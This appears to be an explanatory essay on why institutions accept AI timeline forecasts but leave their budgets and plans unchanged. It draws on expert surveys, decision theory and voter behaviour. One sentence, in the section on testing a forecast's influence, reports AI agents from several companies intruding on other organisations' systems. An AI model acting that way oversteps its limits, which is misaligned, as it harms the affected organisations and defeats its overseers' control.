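# Why institutions accept AI forecasts but fail to change their decisions

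## What AI forecasts say and what counts as accepting one

An institution can accept a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI), repeat it in speeches and official documents, and still leave its budgets, contracts and staffing unchanged. This is an example of the warning-response gap, in which people believe a warning but take no preventive action.

The AI company Anthropic is a recent example. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of expert prediction, quotes him in *Introducing LEAP*. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to moderate its pace (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). METR, a group that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that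 by early November Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

The contrast alone does not show that the company did anything wrong. Amodei was talking about the whole industry, and a company that slows alone loses ground to its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", although the same companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. The speed of a company's research is also an outcome rather than a decision, so it does not show what the company would have spent, or on what, if nobody had made the forecast.

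### Forecast, acceptance and action

A forecast is a statement about the future that later events can confirm or contradict, and it usually includes a probability or a date. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, most often given as a probability by a date, such as a 50% chance by 2047. Many timelines come from expert surveys, in which researchers ask many specialists the same questions and report the median and spread of their answers. Others come from prediction markets or from models that extrapolate the growth of computing power.

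An institution accepts a forecast when it states, in its own documents or through its leaders, that the forecast is credible. Some statements are stronger than others. Anthropic gave a specific date in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, in most disciplines, by 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains a much weaker statement. It cites a pilot study on whether AI research might soon make six years of progress, as much as from 2018 to 2024, in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction, gave it 8%. The report endorses neither number, but it describes the uncertainty as creating "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers and institutions, which amounts to accepting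 that the possibility deserves a plan.

An institution acts on a forecast when it changes its spending, staffing, contracts, rules or plans in a way it would not have without the forecast. Commissioning a study counts as a small action, but giving a speech does not count.

Accepting a forecast does not settle which action is right. Two people who accept the same forecast may still decide differently because they differ in their aims, their constraints and how much risk they will bear, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction and checking. They also think that decision-makers have underused forecasts in the past, partly because of the forecasts themselves. A 20% chance of some event, for example, is little help to an official who wants to know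 whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance.

### Two ways for a warning to fail

Intelligence scholars distinguish two types of warning failure. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviewed for the CIA's journal a book of sixteen case studies that Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie edited at the Norwegian Intelligence School. The editors treat warning as a joint task in which the intelligence service must detect a threat and alert the decision-maker, who must then respond. In a Type A failure, the service fails to detect or communicate the threat. In a Type B failure, policymakers receive the warning but do not act on it.

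Type B, so defined, still includes two situations. Some officials hear a warning and doubt it, as in the remark attributed to Henry Kissinger, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Others believe the warning and do nothing. Only this second group falls into the warning-response gap. Stronger evidence or a plainer briefing may persuade officials who doubt a warning, but it won't help with those who already believe it.

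The book also distinguishes strategic warnings, which are broad and long-term, from tactical warnings, which are specific about time and place and so easier to act on. The political scientist Erik Dahl has argued that prevention depends on detailed tactical warnings and on decision-makers being willing to receive them, even if those decision-makers say they want more strategic analysis. Proctor found nothing in the sixteen cases to contradict Dahl. Most AI timelines are almost purely strategic warnings. They give the probability that AI will reach some level of ability by a given year, which may be decades away, so a weak response to them would fit the wider record of such warnings.

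In one of the sixteen cases, a strategic warning did have an effect. Analysts had warned in general terms that hostile states might acquire critical technology by buying companies, and the warning helped bring about a legal framework. When a buyer connected to Russia later tried to acquire the firm Bergen AS, the government had a law it could use to stop the sale.

### The surveys of AI researchers

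The longest series of AI timelines comes from surveys of researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 survey, with 738 participants, and the 2023 survey, with 2,778. The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date had moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, so most of the shift since 2016 came in the year around the release of ChatGPT.

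The survey's 2047 figure, which people often call its median, as Sarma and colleagues do, comes from averaging probability curves, not from taking the middle answer in a list. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to get that person's probability F(t) that the milestone will have arrived by year t. They then averaged the curves year by year and took the year in which the average reached one half. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the fitting and the averaging both involve judgement calls. Averaging can also hide a great deal of disagreement. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half certain of 2095, the average would be 50% for the sixty years in between.

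The wording of the question changed the answers by decades. Half of the respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, and their answers put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away. The other half were given probabilities and asked for years, and their answers put it 17 years away. A separate group answered about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so this looks like nearly the same event, but the combined forecast for it was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause. Because the answers differ so much, an official who wants a distant date and an official who wants a near one can both quote the same survey correctly.

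Grace and colleagues do not overstate their respondents' expertise, which is in AI research rather than forecasting. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions every month to the same group of more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the questions have answers that can be checked later. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that the great majority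 of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. It also reports wide disagreement, with about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts coming from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a direct question on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened at all. AGI here meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

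- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Another definition, in a footnote to the same post, requires the system to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100 and, on that condition, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median year of 2047. The post's own heading has AGI arriving "by 2050" and leaves out the condition, which makes a difference. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even chance falls somewhere between those years. (The sum is only approximate,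 because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

The panel's date is later than the older survey's, which is odd because its milestone is in most respects easier. The milestone leaves out physical work and allows a cost five times the human wage, whereas Grace and colleagues required machines to be cheaper than human workers. Different samples may explain some of the gap, as may the requirement that the system be on sale and that a majority of the panel recognise it.

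In the same wave, panellists placed AI on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale for the second time. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with level 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, nine months apart, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, although most individuals' answers barely changed.

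### An error in the panel's best-known number

One LEAP result spread further than it should have. The white paper first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the survey had not asked for that probability. titotal explained the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

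Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the period. The white paper confused this with two other questions. Its text implied that experts had given the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote described the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and thinks the panel would pick "rapid" with probability 90% if progress were rapid and 20% if it were not. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. The best answer to the question panellists actually faced also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which the institute used, it is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, about 35% in titotal's example.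 Under absolute error it would be 20%. Few people filling in a long survey will have done this arithmetic, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected the white paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the one the world most closely mirrors. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended the design because predictions about a vote can be scored, unlike private opinions about whether progress was "rapid". He added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report. Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a good deal of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers, and so may have pushed answers upward. Panellists were choosing the closest match, so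 a world with less progress than the "slow" scenario would still count as slow, which partly answers the objection.

An institution that weighs the cost of preparing against the loss that preparing would avoid (the cost-loss ratio) needs a probability, and a predicted share of votes is not one. An agency that quoted the original sentence in late 2025 accepted a forecast that no expert had made. The 2026 AGI question asks for a probability, but it is the probability that the panel will agree, so some ambiguity remains.

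### How the forecasts have fared

Since 2025, forecasts of what AI systems can do have mostly been too low, so institutions have little basis for shelving them as exaggerated.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not typical experts.

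| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
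| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Even this bullish group underestimated revenue by almost half, and it clearly overestimated only public concern. The benchmark forecasts were good, though some starting scores were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had raised the FrontierMath record to 24% around the time the survey opened. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected it later, so accuracy over one year is little help in deciding whose long-range date to believe.

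LEAP's experts did worse on comparable questions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of fifteen, but the institute had found the same tendency to underestimate in an earlier tournament.

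The widest review is by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd himself had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September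 2026.

The bias may be smaller than it appears, because any review in 2026 will tend to catch the forecasters who were too slow. If a milestone forecast for 2050 has already happened, the review can count the forecast as a miss, but if 2050 is too early, no one can count the miss until then. Earlier checks gave different results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 2016 survey of researchers after the release of ChatGPT and judged its forecasts on 32 milestones to have been about right. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks across survey rounds, and researchers in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 of them later than their predecessors had in 2016.

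Still, the people who expected the fastest progress have been moving their forecasts earlier. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the system. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had a median estimate of just before 2029, and the speed-up they now infer from METR's estimate had a probability of less than 4% in his model. Recent evidence about capabilities suggests that an institution that discounted the published forecasts as hype would have adjusted them in the wrong direction. Forecasts of how far those capabilities will change the wider economy have a separate track record.

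### A test of influence

Showing that a forecast changed a decision is much harder than finding a forecast and a decision close together in time. A workable test has three conditions. Documents from the decision itself, such as a budget justification, a board paper or a procurement notice, must mention the forecast. The institution must have departed from its existing plans after the forecast appeared. Finally, no other cause can explain the change equally well.

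The naming requirement excludes coincidence, but an institution may cite a forecast to justify a choice it has already made, which is known as symbolic use. Timing and earlier plans therefore matter too. Rival causes are usually the hardest to rule out. Suppose an AI company doubles its safety staff in the year after its chief executive endorses a short timeline. The company's growth could also explain the hiring. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and a year later the total, with xAI included, was $30.4 billion. In companies growing at that rate, nearly every department gets bigger, and a doubled safety team might be a smaller share of the staff than before.

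Amodei's call for a slower pace has the same problem. It followed several months of incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems, so it may have been a response to those incidents as much as to any timeline. The order of events in the Bergen case is better evidence, since the warning came first, then the law, then the intervention. To pass fully, the case would also need drafting papers for the law that mention the warning, and some reason to think the government would not have legislated without it.

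The test is strict and will miss some real influence, since officials can absorb a forecast from colleagues or the news and never write it down. It counts changes in any direction. A company that reads a short timeline and spends more on building AI faster has changed its decision because of the forecast, and so has one that spends more on safety. An institution can also fail the test without making a mistake. A ministry may study a forecast, find nothing useful that it can yet afford to do, and be right to leave its budget unchanged.

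## When a forecast should change a decision

Whether a ministry should change its budget after a forecast depends on what it could buy, what that would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Decision theory combines these into a threshold probability. Even a large shift in the forecast should change the decision only if it crosses that threshold.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists worked out the simplest rule for people such as farmers and road crews, who must decide whether to protect themselves against bad weather. Suppose that preparing for an event costs C, and that an unprepared institution loses L if the event happens, which it does with probability p. An institution that prepares pays C whether or not the event happens, while one that doesn't prepare loses p × L on average. Preparing is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, so an institution should prepare when p > C/L.

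Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Jack Thompson developed it in the 1950s, partly with Glenn Brier, in papers that Glahn (2004), who worked down the hall from both men, calls landmarks. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the model to deciding when someone should review an answer before release, citing a 1977 paper by Allan Murphy for the standard form.

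Take C = 3 and L = 20, in whatever units the institution counts. The threshold is 3/20, or 15%.

| Change in forecast | Average loss if unprepared | Cost of preparing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 1, then 2 | 3 | Do not prepare, before or after |
| 10% to 20% | 2, then 4 | 3 | Switch to preparing |
| 20% to 60% | 4, then 12 | 3 | Prepare, before and after |

The rise from 20% to 60% would make the most news, but an institution should already have prepared at 20%, and if it did, it has nothing more to do. An outsider who sees a flat budget after a dramatic forecast therefore needs to know whether the institution had already prepared.

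Most institutions can choose among several measures, each with its own threshold. If a second measure costs 8 and would prevent a further loss of 20, it is worth taking when the probability is above 40%, so the institution should take it when the forecast rises to 60%. L must also include only the loss that preparing would avoid, so if the first measure prevents only half of the damage, its threshold doubles to 30%.

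Cost-loss ratios in practice are often low. Richardson lists studies that put them at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A road crew with that last ratio should go out whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%, even though on a night when the chance is 13% the gritting will most likely prove unnecessary. When preparing costs little relative to the loss, the low probability of an event is a poor reason not to prepare.

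### The value of information

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* set out the theory of what a forecast is worth. The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay for it before choosing. It equals how much better the result would be, on average, if they could choose with the information than without it.

With a 20% chance of the event, the institution in the example prepares and pays 3. If it knew for certain whether the event would happen, it would pay 3 only 20% of the time, for an average of 0.6. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.4.

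A real study is worth less than perfect information. Suppose it will revise the probability to either 10% or 30%, with equal chances. At 10% the institution would stop preparing and accept an average loss of 2, and at 30% it would prepare and pay 3. The average is 2.5, so the study is worth 0.5, about a fifth of the value of perfect information. Now suppose the study can only move the probability to 16% or 24%. The institution will prepare and pay 3 either way, so even an accurate study is worth nothing to it. A study is also worth nothing to an agency that has no money to prepare, or whose choice is already fixed by law.

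Richardson measured how much of the benefit of perfect forecasts different users got from a real yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit, and those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose how high the probability had to be before acting. Murphy had shown in 1977 that reliable probabilities are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts whatever the user's cost-loss ratio.

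A study can be worth paying for even if it leaves the plan unchanged. Suppose an institution would stop preparing for an event if a study put its probability at 10%, but would continue at 30%. If the estimate turns out to be 30%, the study was still worth paying for because it could have changed the plan. An unchanged plan shows that a forecast was useless only if no possible result would have changed the plan.

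### The option value of waiting

The cost-loss rule assumes an institution must decide now or never. Most institutions can decide later, and *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" omits the value of waiting.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a widget factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386 on average, so the option to wait is worth $86. The firm should build now if it had to choose now or never, or if the factory cost less than $642, because the lost year of sales would then outweigh the chance of avoiding a mistake. Dixit and Pindyck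 (1994) later developed the theory in a book, which stresses that waiting improves information but never makes it complete.

The same reasoning applies to a threat. Suppose that C = 3 and L = 20 as before, that the threat is real with probability 0.2, and that never preparing is worth zero. Acting now is worth 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1. Suppose also that waiting a year will reveal whether the threat is real, but that a real threat has a 10% chance of striking during that year. An institution that waits pays 3 only if the threat is real and has not yet struck, and it then gains 20 − 3 = 17. Waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 17 = 3.06.

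Waiting is better than acting now by an average of 2.06. It saves the cost of 3 in the 80% of cases where the threat is not real, an average gain of 2.4, which equals the value of perfect information. It loses 17 in the 2% of cases where a real threat strikes early, an average loss of 0.34. Acting now becomes better only if more than about 71% of real threats strike early.

This result depends on the institution learning something during the delay. If it learns nothing, it will prepare at the end of the year anyway, unless the threat has already struck. It then pays 3 with probability 0.98 and avoids the loss of 20 with probability 0.18, so waiting is worth 0.66 and acting now is better. Waiting is justified if there is at least a 14% chance that the question will be settled during the year. If the chance of an early strike is 30% instead of 10%, that minimum rises to 42%.

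An official who says it is too early to act should therefore be able to say what evidence is coming, when, and how likely it is to be decisive. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, cites a similar warning from Adner and Levinthal that a delay counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a limited downside in the meantime and a genuine decision to make at the end. Besides committing now or waiting, a firm in the model can run a small pilot, which teaches it about itself while it postpones the main commitment. Waiting without a pilot preserves flexibility but doesn't teach the firm this. In the threat example, if an institution can learn the truth during the year only by spending 0.5 on a study, then studying and waiting is worth 2.56, far more than acting now or just waiting.

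Critics of AI regulation rely on the option argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the view that rules aimed at a distant threat "should be postponed to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". It contrasts this view with the Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. The philosopher Toby Ord replies more directly in *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks uncertainty about AI timelines will probably last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will remain. Epoch AI's scoring of the forecasts for 2025 gives him some support, since it did little to settle whose long-range dates to believe. For the date of AGI, a year of waiting may therefore be closer to the 0.66 case than to the 3.06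 case. Institutions can still learn a good deal in a year about narrower matters, such as whether a particular safeguard works.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the related question of whether AI developers should add a period of safety research now or once models are stronger. Doing the research now protects more of the development still to come, but later research may be more productive, and its results have less time to go out of date. In the paper's model, waiting is better only if stronger AI does make the research more productive and the knowledge gained earlier would have faded. Even then, the hazard during the wait may be too high.

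### Lead time

Preparation takes time, so the date that matters for a decision is usually well before the forecast's median arrival date. Suppose a measure takes k years to complete, and let F(t) be the chance that the event arrives within t years. Postponing the start by d years leaves the institution unprotected against arrivals between year k and year k + d. If L is the loss from an unprotected arrival, the delay adds an expected loss of L × [F(k + d) − F(k)], which depends on the chance of arrival in that window rather than on the median.

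The LEAP panel's answers on AGI, which imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, show how much difference this makes. Suppose a reform of training and benefits takes thirteen years, again with C = 3 and L = 20. An official who plans backwards from the headline date of 2050 would begin in 2037 and have a 40% chance of being too late. Beginning at the end of 2026 would cut that chance to 20%, which reduces the expected loss by 4 (0.2 × 20). Interest aside, waiting can save at most the reform's whole cost of 3, so nothing the official might learn by 2037 would justify it.

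A single year's delay is much easier to defend. If the 20 points are spread evenly over the eleven years, each year of delay costs about 0.36, and a 12% chance of learning that the reform is unnecessary would offset that. The argument for waiting should weaken with each year in which the institution learns nothing. If the institution makes the same argument eleven years in a row, it will have delayed the reform until 2037.

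Starting early does not help if AGI arrives before 2039, and that case calls for quicker measures. An institution also cannot rely on a clear sign that AGI is near, unless the sign will come at least thirteen years in advance.

Ord compares officials who pick whichever credible date they like to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, but he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If a 15% chance is enough to justify acting, any protection that an institution can build quickly ought to be in place well before 2038.

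*Enough about AI timelines* describes people who make the opposite error, treating the median forecast as a deadline and abandoning projects that would peak in 2029 for quicker, worse ones. A post on the blog Multiplier works through such a choice, whether to take a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective in AI policy. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, a seven-year career without the degree is worth exactly as much as a five-year career with it. Replacing the single date with a spread of dates makes taking the degree slightly better, and weighting the years by how important their decisions are likely to be makes it clearly better. But if work done before 2029 also counts three times as much as work in the following eight years, because fewer people are doing it and the problem is easier to target, skipping the degree is better.

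The result depends on the factor of three, and the post acknowledges that its weights may be "totally wrong". Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives reasons for the opposite view, including that a longer wait lets people build up more resources before the critical period. The case for acting on the early tail in the training reform requires only a lead time and a loss, not weights of this kind.

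### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

*Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) contrasts weather forecasts, which have no feedback because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, with a central bank's inflation forecast, which affects interest rates and through them inflation. AI timelines are more like the inflation forecast, because a short timeline may attract investment that brings the event closer, or prompt restrictions that delay it.

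*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models self-fulfilling forecasts with a formula. If the true probability is p and the published forecast is f, the probability after publication is αf + (1 − α)p, where α, between 0 and 1, measures the forecast's influence. With α = 0.5, publishing a forecast of 60% when the true probability is 20% raises that probability to 40%. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the scenario's writers deny hoping for "a self-fulfilling-prophecy effect" and say they hope the scenario does not happen. This denial is about motives, but a forecast can affect investment regardless of what its writers hope.

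In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that feedback makes accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle find a number that remains true after people react to it. Their proofs assume that the reaction changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, which isn't the case when an agency acts only above a threshold. Suppose an agency acts on any forecast above 15%, and its action cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 5%. Any published forecast above 15% then makes the true chance 5%, and any other leaves it at 20%, so no published forecast can be accurate.

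When a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecaster can publish two numbers, such as 20% if the agency does nothing and 5% if it acts. The agency needs both to decide whether to act. A single accurate number may be less useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that calibrated forecasts are always achievable when forecasts influence outcomes, but not always desirable. For instance, a 20% forecast that everyone ignores can be perfectly calibrated even though acting on it would have prevented most of the harm.

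Feedback also makes track records harder to interpret. Suppose some quantity will reach 10 if the government does nothing, and a government response will reduce it by the amount of the forecast. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a response, the unbiased forecast is about 6.7, but the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 6. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu prove more generally that a forecaster who is unsure how the decision-maker will react does best with a forecast biased towards zero. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm because the disaster did not happen.

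### Limits of the model

Applying the rule requires a probability, and there may be no good estimate for extreme AI events. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that people struggle even to describe in advance how such an event would unfold, let alone estimate its frequency or damage. It often helps to ask instead what probability would justify the measure. The specialists who gave a 20% probability to a sudden acceleration of AI research and the superforecasters who gave it 8% should both support a measure with a threshold of 5% and reject one with a threshold of 30%. They would disagree about a measure with a threshold of 15%, and the decision could then depend on how their forecasts are combined, since a simple average gives 14%, just below the threshold.

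The rule also gives no help in choosing between threats when the possible losses are extremely large. As L grows without limit, C/L falls to zero, and under the rule it is worth paying for protection against any threat that is not strictly impossible. One solution is to put a finite value on lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American policymakers use. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even with no weight on future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up 4% of GDP during Covid-19 to address a mortality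 risk of about 0.3%.

The simple rule also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average outcomes. In a talk, Jones (2025) compared faster economic growth from AI with a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. Someone with low risk aversion (logarithmic utility) would accept a 33% chance of extinction for that growth. With the higher risk aversion that economists also consider, the acceptable chance falls to 2% or less, but it rises to 25% if AI would also halve death rates from other causes.

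If a technology could do irreversible harm, carrying on with it may be the step that cannot be undone, whereas for Pindyck's firm that step is spending money on the factory. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and that can never scale it back down, so holding back now preserves the option of stopping later. They prove that a regulator who does not know how the firm learns, or how far its interests differ from society's, gets the best guaranteed result by capping the technology's growth in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The option value of waiting can therefore be an argument for government regulation. But the value of waiting also depends on the speed of learning. In a climate exercise, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics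 and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, and that the case for early action is stronger when learning is slow and tipping points may be close.

Sometimes no available measure would reduce the loss. An institution is then right not to buy one, however likely the threat is, but it still has to decide whether to fund research. Suppose that a research project costs 0.2 and has a 10% chance of discovering the measure with C = 3 and L = 20. If the threat has a 20% probability, the measure would be worth 1, so the project is worth 0.1, which is less than it costs. At 60%, the measure would be worth 9 and the project 0.9. The rise from 20% to 60% changed nothing for an institution that already had the measure, but it should change the research budget of one that lacks it. Jones's figures for spending also depend on how effective the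 spending would be, which is often the least certain number in AI safety.

For AI, the model's most doubtful assumption is that whoever pays C also bears L. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for a firm that does not bear all the harm it causes, or that keeps an outsized share of the gains. Elected officials may be in a similar position if voters notice the cost but not the loss avoided. Suppose an institution pays the full cost of 3 but would bear only 5 of the total loss of 20. Its threshold for acting is 3/5, or 60%, while society's is still 15%. At a forecast of 40%, it will rationally do nothing, and society will be worse off by 5 on average than if it had acted. Making the institution liable for the whole loss, or subsidizing 2.25 of the cost, would lower its threshold to 15%.

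## Political and organisational explanations for inaction

An official can believe a forecast, know that preparing would benefit society, and still have good reasons of their own to do nothing. Political scientists and organisational scholars have proposed at least six explanations for this. Each implies that a different change would get the institution to act, so researchers can test them against one another.

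### Voters reward relief more than prevention

The best-known evidence on voters comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 American counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning. They then estimated whether the president's party gained votes where either kind of spending had risen, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote share.

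Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. On average, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Federal budgets also favoured relief, with average annual spending of $3.05 billion between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

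Preparedness spending nevertheless saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. When they include later years and allow for interest and the decay of the investments, they estimate a return of about $15 per dollar. These are averages over past projects, so the next project might return less.

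Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to local governments for work such as clearing debris. Because just 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid directly to them. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of media coverage, so they could not tell whether voters disliked preparedness or had not heard about it.

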